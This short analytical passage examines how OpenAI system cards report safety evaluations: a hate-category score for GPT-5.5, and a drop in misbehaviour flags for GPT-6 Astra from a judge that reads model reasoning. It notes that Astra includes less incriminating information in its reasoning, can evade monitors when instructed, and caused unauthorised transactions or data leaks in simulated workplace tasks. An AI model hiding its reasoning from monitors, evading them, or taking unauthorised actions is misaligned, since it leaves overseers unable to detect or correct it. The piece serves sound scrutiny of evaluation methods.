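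For a later model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI investigated a low score of 0.868 in the "hate" category and found that it came from requests to translate disallowed text, which didn't violate its policies. It published the original score with a note explaining this. In the note, OpenAI doesn't say whether the same requests lowered the older models' scores. Checking for false alarms only where the new model looks worse can bias the comparison in its favour.

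OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of internal coding work in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge assigned the flags by reading the models' reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so the judge could miss a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour. If there were no false flags, this would explain the whole reduction only if the share of misbehaviour the judge caught was less than half as large for Astra as for Sol.

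Other results in the system card make that explanation less likely. In simulated workplace tasks without an added confirmation policy, Astra caused outcomes such as unauthorised transactions or data leaks 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for Sol. OpenAI also notes that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade them. A reader would need the judge's sensitivity for each model, measured against labels that don't rely on the models' reasoning, to find out how much of the 53% came from the judge.
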